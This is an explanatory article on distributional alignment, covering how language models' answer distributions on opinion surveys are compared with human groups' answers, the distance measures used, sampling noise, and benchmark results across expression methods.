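# Matching a population's spread of opinion: how far the score depends on a language model's ability to sample

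## Matching a population's spread of opinion: what is compared with what

Distributional alignment is how closely the spread of a language model's answers across all the options of a survey question matches the spread of a human group's answers. Since 2023, researchers have put opinion-poll questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the resulting percentages with those that pollsters got from people.

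In one such question, from June 2019, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans how much they understood about what companies do with the data they collect. The four ordered options were "a great deal", "some", "very little" and "nothing". If a hypothetical group splits 40/30/20/10 over these options, those shares are its opinion distribution. If a model is asked the same question a hundred times and picks "a great deal" every time, its opinion distribution is 100/0/0/0. The model has picked the group's most common answer, but the match is poor, because 60 of its hundred answers would have to change before the percentages agreed.

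The poor match has several possible causes. The model may not have learned how the group's opinions divide. It may be able to write out "40, 30, 20, 10" on request but unable to vary its answer from one call to the next. Or training may have given it a fixed answer to questions of this kind, which it repeats regardless of what it could report about the group.

### How a model arrives at an answer

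A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. When a question has lettered options and the reply is a single letter, the software picks only one token, so the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" determine how often each option comes up.

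Temperature, T, is a setting of that picking step. The software divides every score by T before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. If those are 40/30/20/10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 53/30/13/3, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 33/28/23/16. As T approaches zero, the first option's probability approaches 100 percent.

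A model whose probabilities match the group's perfectly will therefore still answer "a great deal" every time at temperature zero. A model that puts 99% of its probability on that option will give the same answer almost every time even at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to 1 fixes the first problem completely. Raising it above 1 may not fix the second, because a higher temperature only rescales the existing probabilities, and the small ones on the other options would already have to be in the right relation to one another.

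Researchers can also skip the draws and read the probabilities of the letters directly (the log-probability distribution), or ask the model to write percentages for the whole group. The choice among these expression methods matters a good deal.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, human preferences and reinforcement learning.

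*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes pretraining as estimating a distribution, since the training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to opinions. If many internet users have answered a question in the training text, pretraining pushes the model to give each answer about as often as they did. The population in that argument is people who write online, a different group from the adults whom Pew recruits by post.

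Wagner and Abend point out that reinforcement learning rewards single responses, not distributions, so total reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring response. In practice, developers add a penalty for straying far from the pretrained model, which limits this concentration to some degree. How far post-training narrows the range of responses in real models is an empirical question.

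The narrow answer is also the right one if a user wants the model to guess how one randomly chosen member of the example group replied. A model that says "a great deal" every time is right in 40% of cases, while one that draws its guesses in the group's own proportions is right in only 30% (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). Wagner and Abend make the same point with a coin biased towards heads, where always guessing heads gives the most accurate predictions and matching the coin's true odds lowers the accuracy. So a model that treats a survey question as a request for the best single guess will fail a test of distributional alignment, and will do worse on it the better it is at guessing.

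### Where the comparison came from

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern by comparing language models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021, with the answers of thousands of respondents per wave. The team tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they took the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, left out the refusal option, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and measured the distance between this distribution and the percentages of people who chose each option.

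*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compares models' answers with people's to find out whose opinions the models convey. A question about gun laws has no correct answer to train towards, and any reply, even a refusal, conveys an opinion that may influence the reader. On most topics, the models' opinions differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change differ from each other. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the public than any of the models was.

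One OpinionQA result closely resembles the invented case above. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a post-trained model of the time, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. To find out which groups favored that option, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions with a temperature of 0.001, which left only each group's most popular answer. The model's answers were then close to the most popular views of liberals and moderates. The researchers note that if they had compared only top answers, they would have judged the model highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers left out the disagreement among Democrats.

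Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions with answers by country, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one post-trained model from Anthropic. They worried that a model that over-represents some countries' views could spread them and make people's beliefs more alike. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Here too, the model's answers were far more concentrated on one option than people's were. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks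 and 83% of Russians chose it.

Neither team calls a perfect match the goal. Santurkar and colleagues describe their dataset as a probe and warn against optimising for it, because a model that matched the public exactly would also reproduce the public's prejudices. Durmus and colleagues make no claim about the ideal level of representation.

The *Roadmap*, by Sorensen and colleagues, goes further and argues that developers should increase the match for some purposes. It distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers in its response, so on the Pew question it would present all four positions. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model is "as likely to provide response y as the reference population" for a given prompt, so on the Pew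 question it would answer "a great deal" in 40% of its replies and "nothing" in 10%.

The uses they list for distributional pluralism are mostly simulations, such as testing a survey on a model before paying for respondents or filling a simulated society with agents. They also note its drawbacks. A harmful view held by a tenth of the population would appear in a tenth of the model's replies, and a company running a customer-service bot has no use for replies that vary at random.

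Simulation had become the main motive for measuring the match by 2024, when *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto) turned it into a ranked task. The paper defines distributional alignment as the average distance between the model's distribution and the group's, over all groups and questions, with lower numbers better. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which began as probes, as two widely used benchmarks of distributional alignment.

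A bad score means different things depending on why someone measures the match. Someone worried about influence cares about what the model's users will read, so an answer that never varies is a real finding about the product. Someone who wants to simulate a survey can ask the model for percentages and write code that draws respondents at random from them. If those percentages are accurate, the model's inability to sample from them is only an inconvenience.

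### Two senses of calibration

The *Roadmap* also describes a distributionally pluralistic model as "well-calibrated" to a population. "Calibrated" has an older meaning in machine learning, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

In the older sense, calibration is a match between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. An evaluator needs the correct answers to check this. In the *Roadmap*'s sense, calibration is a match between the frequencies of a model's outputs and a target distribution. No single reply is right or wrong in this sense, so an evaluator compares the tally of many replies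 with the target.

A model can have one kind of calibration without the other. Suppose again that the task is to guess the answer of a random member of the example group. A model that always replies "a great deal, and I am 40% sure" is perfectly calibrated in the older sense, but its opinion distribution is 100/0/0/0. A second model draws its guesses 40/30/20/10 and gives 100% confidence each time. Its guesses match the group's distribution perfectly, but it is badly overconfident because it is right only 30% of the time.

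Writers switch between the two senses of "calibrated." Durmus and colleagues explain their model's lopsided answers by saying that models trained on human feedback tend to be less well calibrated than pretrained ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report a similar decline, but in the calibration of confidence in answers that can be correct or incorrect. Token probabilities that are too sharp could produce both faults, so a common cause is plausible, but evidence for one fault is not evidence for the other. It helps to give the ability that matters to opinion surveys a separate name, calibrated sampling, which means producing each answer, over many draws, at its frequency in the intended distribution.

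Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take a related distinction from earlier work, between uncertainty that lies in the question and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. The first kind exists because several answers are valid, and no amount of learning removes it. A model that spreads its probability 25/25/25/25 over the Pew options may be describing an evenly divided group or may have no information about the group, and the probabilities alone are not enough to tell which.

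### Steered and unsteered measurement

An evaluator can ask the model the survey question alone, or first tell it which group to represent, which is called steering. Santurkar and colleagues specified the group in the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biographical reply, or in an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. Meister and colleagues add a version whose prompt also contains the group's true percentages on the five most similar questions.

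An unsteered score shows which group the model resembles by default. It cannot be high for every group, because Democrats and Republicans disagree and one distribution cannot match both. It is also unclear whose opinions the model should match, a difficulty that Sorensen and colleagues raise for any general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT. A steered score measures how well the model does a stated task, and a capable model could in principle do well for both Democrats and Republicans.

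In the early studies, steering helped modestly. Most of the OpinionQA models moved towards the group in the prompt, but the gaps between well-represented and badly represented groups remained. In GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Without steering, their model gave "morally unacceptable" 0.8%, while about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose it. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model gave that answer 73.9% and gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen "morally acceptable". Steering had replaced one dominant answer with another and still did not reproduce the division among Russians. The wording may be partly responsible, because "someone from Russia" is one person, and the best single guess about one person is a single answer.

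In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish steerability from distributional alignment for a similar reason. They add coverage, which is a model's ability to produce every valid answer. A model that picks each of the four Pew options 25% of the time covers them all, but it doesn't match a population that splits 40/30/20/10.

### What a single score mixes together

A distributional alignment score thus depends on the model's knowledge of the group, its ability to express a distribution by the evaluator's chosen method, and how it tends to answer such questions. A failure in any of these can produce the same 100/0/0/0 distribution. Knowledge may not always be the weak point. Meister and colleagues found that the models they ranked described a group's opinions more accurately when they wrote out percentages than when they produced a string of sample answers, a difference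 they call the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

How to interpret a low score depends on whether it mainly reflects the model's knowledge, its ability to sample or its disposition. If it reflects knowledge, it is a warning to anyone who wants to simulate that group with the model, however they draw the samples. If it reflects the ability to sample, it is weak evidence about whose views the model has absorbed, and a few lines of code might raise it. Disposition is closest to what people usually mean by alignment, but researchers can infer it from a survey score only after accounting for the other two.

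## What the distance measures reward: spread, direction and ignorance

A model can fail to match a group's opinion distribution in spread, for example by giving one answer where people give four, or in direction, by favouring answers that few people choose. A distributional alignment score combines both errors into a single number, and its formula determines how much each error lowers the score. Common formulas penalise too little spread so heavily that a model that correctly identifies a group's most common answer can score below one that has no information about the group.

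### Three distances

Total variation distance (TV) is the simplest. If p_i is the share of people who choose option i and q_i is the model's share for it, then

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option. It equals the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the percentages to match. Meister and colleagues' benchmark uses this measure.

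TV ignores the order of the options, and Santurkar and colleagues rejected it for that reason. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all" both get a TV of 1, though the first is plainly nearer. They chose the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each share multiplied by the number of positions it moves. For ordered options it is easy to compute: add up the shares from the first option onwards, do the same for the model, and sum the gaps between the two running totals. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so their alignment score is

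$$A = 1 - \frac{W(p,q)}{N-1}$$

averaged over questions, with 1 for a perfect match. The formula needs a number for every option. Santurkar and colleagues numbered the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and placed a closing option such as "neither" at the mean of the others. Equal steps are an assumption, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution with Wasserstein results because the real distances between categories may be unequal. Nobody knows whether "some" is as far from "very little" as it is from "a great deal".

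Other questions have no order at all, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Jensen-Shannon divergence suits these. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), which has two drawbacks here. It becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to an option that somebody chose, and it changes when p and q swap places. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that such a swap could reverse a verdict on whether a model is representative. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

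$$JSD(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}KL(p\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,m)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1. Papers report either this divergence or its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. The two are very different for small values. For example, a divergence of 0.04 is a distance of 0.20. Durmus and colleagues used 1 minus the distance as their similarity score for GlobalOpinionQA, and said their method would work with any other metric.

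Later studies differ in which of the three measures they use, and some use more than one. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applies Wasserstein to ordered questions and Jensen-Shannon to the rest. The gender-bias study averages these two with equal weight, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports TV and Wasserstein side by side. The choice of measure can change which model scores best. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with human respondents in security surveys. Agreement appeared high under Jensen-Shannon divergence, but was lower under a score based on chi-square, which also produced a markedly different ranking.

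### An informed model against an ignorant one

The table shows how four possible models score against the example group, whose answers split 40/30/20/10 from "a great deal" to "nothing". Lower is better for the two distances, and higher is better for the Wasserstein score.

| Model's answers | TV | Wasserstein score | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "a great deal" (100/0/0/0) | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.63 |
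| Always "some" (0/100/0/0) | 0.70 | 0.733 | 0.70 |
| Reversed shares (10/20/30/40) | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.39 |
| Uniform guess (25/25/25/25) | 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.20 |

The Wasserstein score in the top row comes from the running totals, which are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the group and 1 throughout for the model. The gaps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 1.0, so the score is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.667.

The uniform guess scores best in every column. It uses only the number of options and no knowledge of the group, yet it beats the model that always answers "a great deal", which correctly identifies the group's most common answer. The model with reversed shares gets the direction of the group's opinion wrong, but it also beats the constant "a great deal" under TV and Jensen-Shannon and ties with it under Wasserstein.

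A model can score worse than a uniform guess without collapsing completely. Suppose it starts from the true 40/30/20/10 split and moves probability to "a great deal" from the other three options, in proportion to their size. Its TV reaches the uniform guess's 0.20 when "a great deal" is at 60%, and its Wasserstein distance equals the uniform guess's at 70%. Beyond those points the uniform guess scores better, even though the model still ranks all four answers correctly.

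The best single answer to repeat also depends on the measure. Under TV it is the most common option, while under Wasserstein it is the median, the option at which the running total passes one half, which for this group is "some". A model that habitually picks a moderate option can therefore get a respectable Wasserstein score on many questions, even if it can't predict the most popular answer to any of them.

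The Wasserstein distance generally penalizes concentrated answers less than TV does. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) repeats its main analysis with both measures and attributes the difference to where the concentrated probability falls, which is usually next to the group's most common answer. The paper's scores imply that when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered OpinionQA questions as a member of a named group, its log-probability distribution was 0.55 from the human one under TV and 0.24 under the Wasserstein distance divided by N − 1. The same switch lowered the distance by only 0.12 for the model's verbalized distribution, the percentages it wrote out as text. Part of any reported gap between the two ways of questioning a model therefore comes from the choice of distance.

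Liu and colleagues also scored direction separately. Their "soft accuracy" compares only the most likely answer in each distribution. It is 1 if the model and group agree, and falls by 1/(N − 1) for each step between their answers on a scale of N options. On questions from the World Values Survey, with the model told which country to represent, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a soft accuracy of 0.80 by log-probabilities and 0.81 by written percentages. Its alignment scores were 0.77 and 0.88, respectively. The written percentages were hardly better at picking the top answer, and nearly all of their advantage in alignment came from a more human spread.

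### What counts as a good score

A distance means little until one knows what a model without knowledge would score, and *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* criticizes the early opinion studies on this point. Meister and colleagues supplied such a baseline, the uniform guess. Its TV averages 0.363 over their three datasets, which is lower, and so better, than the raw log-probabilities of every model they ranked by that method achieved. On their GlobalOpinionQA questions alone, its TV is 0.486, because the answers there are more lopsided. A model with a TV of 0.42 would thus be worse than a uniform guess on the whole benchmark but better than one on GlobalOpinionQA.

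Their other baseline puts all the probability on the group's most common answer, as a perfectly informed but fully collapsed model would. They report a TV of 0.712 for it in the results table and 0.707 in the text. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the uniform baseline's 0.363. The TV of a collapsed model like this is 1 minus the share of the top answer, so 0.712 would mean that only 29% of people chose the most popular answer on average. On questions with four options, groups that evenly divided would be within about 0.13 of uniform on average, far less than 0.363. Either the questions have many more options than the paper's examples suggest, or the baseline was not computed as described. It is still plausible that this baseline does worse than the uniform one, as it also does in the worked example.

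Comparing people with each other can provide a baseline at the other end of the scale. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the distributions of labels that human annotators and language models gave to political speeches. The combined models had a TV of 0.49 from the humans. Splitting the human annotators and comparing them with each other gave 0.45, so most of the 0.49 was disagreement that humans showed among themselves. Randomized model labels gave 0.75.

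### Error from a limited number of draws

Chance is another source of distance when evaluators count a model's answers over repeated draws. Even a perfect sampler will usually miss the target somewhat, just as ten fair coin flips give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time.

The size of this error is easy to approximate. Suppose a sampler draws n answers from the true distribution. The observed fraction for an option with share p varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). If the variation is roughly normal, the average absolute miss is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. TV is half the sum of these misses over the options, so

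$$E[TV] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For a 40/30/20/10 split, the four square roots are 0.49, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.30, which sum to 1.65. With 30 draws, the factor in front of the sum is 1/13.7, so the expected TV is 0.12. It falls to 0.03 with 500 draws and rises to 0.21 with 10. With 10 draws, then, a perfect sampler is expected to score no better than a model that simply states 25% for each option.

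Thirty draws is realistic, because one of Meister and colleagues' methods has the model write a string of 30 answers. They simulated 30 draws from each group's true distribution and got an average TV of 0.115, close to the 0.12 in the example. This discretization error, as they call it, was 0.092 on GlobalOpinionQA, again because the answers are more lopsided. In one of their examples, 95% of Pakistanis call drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, and a perfect sampler with 30 draws would miss that distribution by only about 0.05.

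Raw TV therefore can't be compared between questions, or between studies that use different numbers of draws. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, correct for this with excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the TV expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. They estimate the expected TV by simulation and usually draw 500 answers per question. An excess TV of 0 means the model samples as well as a perfect sampler.

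The correction is less exact for a collapsed model. A model that always answers "a great deal" has a TV of 0.60 however many draws the evaluator takes, because its answers never vary. Its excess TV is 0.48 with 30 draws and 0.57 with 500, because the correction subtracts noise that was never in its score. This makes the model look closer to the population than it is, especially with few draws. At the 500 draws that Arabi and colleagues use, the effect is small for a question with four options.

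The human percentages contain the same kind of error, and excess TV doesn't remove it. Pew's polls have thousands of respondents, so the error hardly matters for the US public as a whole. But Meister and colleagues also built a dataset on whether people would read particular books, with about 18 ratings per book from each group. If Democrats at large split 40/30/20/10 on a book, the TV between that split and a sample of 18 would average 0.16, so a model that gave the true split exactly would still get a TV of about 0.16.

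### Groups that are easy to match

A uniform guess does best against groups whose own answers are nearly uniform. This affects any ranking of groups by how well a model matches them.

Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to write percentages for World Values Survey questions, in prompts that named no country. They ranked 66 countries and regions by the Wasserstein alignment score between those percentages and the answers people there gave. Mongolia came second, just behind the United States, and Myanmar came last. Mongolia ranked ahead of Canada, Australia and Britain even though the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

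Their explanation is that Mongolians' answers are close to evenly spread. The model's percentages are also flat. Their normalized entropy, which is 0 when one option takes everything and 1 when the split is even, averages 0.87, compared with 0.77 for people across the 66 places. Two flat distributions are close to each other regardless of why each is flat.

Comparing the scores with those of a uniform guess shows how much of the result this accounts for.

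| Country | OLMo's score | Uniform guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

For the United States, the model closes 46% of the distance between a uniform guess and a perfect match, compared with 18% for Mongolia and 7% for Myanmar. The scores at the top of the ranking are nearly tied even though the model improves on a uniform guess by very different amounts. Most of Myanmar's deficit already appears in the uniform column.

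OLMo ranked Mongolia second, higher than any of the other five models that Liu and colleagues tested, which placed it between eighth and 26th. They also re-ranked the countries after mixing each model's written percentages with its more concentrated log-probabilities. Mongolia fell for all six models, dropping to tenth for OLMo. This supports the view that its rank depended on flatness. It is weaker evidence of how well the models understand Mongolia, since more concentrated answers would tend to lower the score of any country with flat opinions. Liu and colleagues do not rule out that OLMo's opinions really are close to Mongolians'.

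*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier found the same pattern on a larger scale. It applied Santurkar and colleagues' score to US demographic groups and Durmus and colleagues' score to countries. Under both, every model it tested was closer to the uniform distribution than to any group of people. When a model's answers are spread that evenly, the group it "represents" best may simply be the one whose own answers are spread most evenly.

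### Measuring spread alone

Since TV, Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon all mix spread with direction, a researcher who wants to know whether a model varies its answers enough needs a separate measure. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the chance that two independent answers to the same question coincide, which they call the collision probability:

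$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

A group split 40/30/20/10 has a collision probability of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The inverse, 3.3, is the effective number of choices, meaning that the group's answers match as often as if people picked at random among 3.3 equally popular options. The collision ratio R divides the model's collision probability by the group's. A value above 1 indicates mode collapse, where the model concentrates its answers on one or a few options although many are valid. A value below 1 indicates over-dispersion, or too much variety.

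Always answering "a great deal" gives a collision probability of 1 and so an R of 3.3. The uniform guess has a collision probability of 0.25 and an R of 0.83, which means its answers are slightly too varied. The model with reversed shares has an R of exactly 1, because it spreads its answers as the group does, but over the wrong options. R isolates spread because it doesn't depend on which options receive which shares.

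Skobelev and colleagues estimate human agreement as the share of pairs of different respondents in a demographic group who gave the same answer. Not pairing respondents with themselves avoids overstating agreement in small groups. They applied the ratio to two American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and to the World Values Survey, using a prompt that described the group. They tested four small post-trained models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Before any further training, three of them had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means they offered between a third and two thirds of the human variety. All three were most collapsed on the World Values Survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, so collapse is common among post-trained models but not universal. However, each median covers thousands of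 question-group pairs, and even when it is near 1, some pairs may have far too little variety and others too much.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the group to the model. A model that comes close enough to the group's distribution must therefore also have nearly the right spread, as measured by the collision ratio. But a model can have the right spread and still be far from the group's distribution, as the model with reversed shares is, with a TV of 0.40.

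## Ways of reading an opinion distribution out of a model

A language model has no table of percentages for a survey question, so an evaluator has to choose how to get them. This choice can matter more than the choice of model. On the benchmark of Meister and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a total variation distance (TV) from human groups of 0.229 when it wrote out percentages and 0.550 when the researchers read the probabilities of its answer letters. Lower is better, and a uniform guess scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much better than the guess with the first method and much worse with the second.

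### The methods

To get a log-probability distribution, the evaluator asks the model for one answer and looks at the probability it gave each option. Liu and colleagues, whose prompts follow the benchmark's, tell the model to "simulate an answer from" a named group and to reply with a single character. Five solved examples come first, only to show the format. The evaluator then takes the probability of each option letter as the first token of the reply and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, the result is 40/30/20/10. This method takes one call and has no sampling noise, but it requires the developer to provide the probabilities, which Anthropic did not do for the models in the benchmark. Models typically err by putting nearly all the probability on one or two options. Pham,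 Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, add that small changes to the wording or format of the options can shift the result.

Temperature scaling starts from the same probabilities and flattens or sharpens them. For each dataset and type of prompt, Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that brought the model closest to the human answers, so their scaled scores show the best that rescaling could do. A researcher without the survey results couldn't choose the temperature this way. Scaling also doesn't change how the model ranks the options, so it can't correct a model that favours the wrong answer.

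One of the scaled results looks like a mistake. When the prompt only named the group, the total variation distance (TV) for Meta's open model Llama 3 70B on the benchmark's GlobalOpinionQA questions rose from 0.462 to 0.546 after temperature scaling. A temperature chosen to minimise the distance should never increase it, because a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Liu and colleagues instead used fixed temperatures that were not fitted to human answers. On OpinionQA, their scores imply that the average TV of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 was 0.61 at temperature 0, 0.54 at temperature 1 and 0.47 at temperature 2, the highest setting that model services usually accept. Raising the temperature helped, but a uniform guess still does better on these questions, with a TV of 0.381.

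With repeated draws, the evaluator sends the same single-answer prompt in many separate calls and counts the replies. At temperature 1, the counts approach the log-probability distribution as the number of calls grows, so they become about as concentrated. The method works with any chatbot, but it needs many calls because a small number of draws gives a noisy result.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used five draws per question at a temperature of 0.7, so each estimated share could only be a multiple of 20%. Even if a model's probabilities matched the example group's 40/30/20/10 split perfectly, five draws at temperature 1 would give an expected TV of 0.29, worse than the uniform guess's 0.20. A temperature of 0.7 would also sharpen the probabilities to about 46/31/17/6.

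Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of concentration in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a list of 300 US airports and asked where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly. In 300 separate calls at temperature 0.2, it named Chicago O'Hare every time. At temperature 1, it named O'Hare in 97% of calls and Midway, Chicago's other large airport, in the rest. When they asked for probabilities instead, about 20 replies at each temperature together named 34 or 35 airports. They had no data on real travellers, so the test shows that the two methods disagree but not which is closer to people's choices.

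In the sequence method, the model writes 30 sample answers in one reply, as a string of letters, and the evaluator counts them. The model can see the letters it has already written, so the draws are not independent. When Meister and colleagues had GPT-4 write out a series of coin flips, the probability it gave to heads changed from one position to the next. This dependence could help, because a model that kept count could write 12 As, 9 Bs, 6 Cs and 3 Ds and match the example group exactly, while 30 independent draws would miss by 0.12 on average. The benchmark's discretization error of 0.115 is therefore not a lower limit for this method.

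To get a verbalized distribution, the evaluator asks the model for percentages, the model writes something like "A: 40%, B: 30%, C: 20%, D: 10%", and a program reads the numbers from the text. Kambhatla and colleagues averaged three such replies, rescaled any that did not sum to 100% and discarded invalid ones. The typical error is percentages that are too even.

Both the sequence and the percentages depend on the model following unusual instructions. In tests by Meister and colleagues, Llama-3-8B produced a valid sequence 45% of the time and valid percentages 40% of the time. The older Llama-2-70B produced valid percentages 97% of the time but a valid sequence only 3% of the time. Meister and colleagues left such models out of the ranking.

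The prompts for these methods also set different tasks. Liu and colleagues' prompt for percentages tells the model to rely on its "understanding of how humans may respond", while their prompt for log-probabilities asks for an answer from the group. If the model treats the second prompt as asking for its best single guess, it should concentrate its probability on one answer. So when written percentages score better than log-probabilities, the difference may come partly from the prompts and partly from the model's inability to turn a distribution it can describe into varied answers.

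### The benchmark results

Meister and colleagues were the first to compare several expression methods on the same opinion questions and groups. They used three datasets:

- 100 OpinionQA questions, drawn from 500 on which US groups often disagree, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people.
- 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions, chosen for large differences between countries, with the answers of people in 19 countries.
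- A new set of 235 books from a *New York Times* list, for which 346 people rated how likely they were to read 26 books each. The groups were Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

They steered the models by naming the group, either alone or with its true percentages on five similar questions. To stop the models from copying these percentages, they found the ten most similar questions and kept the five whose answers were distributed most differently.

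The table gives the average TV over the three datasets and both kinds of steering. Lower is better, and a uniform guess scores 0.363.

| Model | Written percentages | 30-answer sequence | Scaled log-probabilities | Raw log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.469 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
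| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.296 | 0.455 |

Changing the method moves GPT-4's score by 0.321, while changing the model moves the score by at most 0.065 when all the models write percentages. Among the three models with raw log-probabilities, GPT-4 scores worst and GPT-3.5 best by that method, but the ranking reverses when they write percentages. Researchers who used only log-probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 represented these groups less well than its less capable predecessor.

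The benchmark did not include repeated draws. Many draws at temperature 1 would score roughly the same as the raw log-probabilities, so a simulation that asks GPT-4 for one respondent's answer at a time would probably do about as badly as the last column.

The results differ greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's written percentages had a TV of 0.181 when the prompt named the group, less than half the 0.381 of a uniform guess. On the books, a uniform guess scored 0.223, and no model beat it by any method when the prompt only named the group. The closest was GPT-3.5's sequence, at 0.226. Even when the prompt included the group's answers about five other books, the best written percentages, from Opus, only reached 0.207. The models evidently had much more information about how Democrats and Republicans differ over politics than about how they differ in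 what they like to read, and no expression method can make up for missing information.

Written percentages also had no clear advantage when the prompt named no group. GPT-4 then scored 0.400 on OpinionQA with percentages and 0.389 with a sequence, both slightly worse than a uniform guess. Naming the group cut the score for percentages by more than half. When Kambhatla and colleagues added the group to the prompt on their own selection of OpinionQA questions, the average score for written percentages barely changed. The choice of questions may explain the difference, because Meister and colleagues drew theirs from questions that divide the groups.

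### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

Meister and colleagues take written percentages as a measure of what a model knows about a group and the sequence as a measure of how well it simulates the group. Their knowledge-to-simulation gap is the percentage by which the error grows from one to the other:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{TV_{\text{sequence}}}{TV_{\text{verbalized}}} - 1$$

The gap is about 21% for GPT-4 (0.278/0.229 − 1), 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for Haiku, 35% for Llama 3 70B and 44% for Opus. Meister and colleagues had seen a related failure in a simpler test, where the prompt stated the odds of a biased coin but the log-probabilities did not match them.

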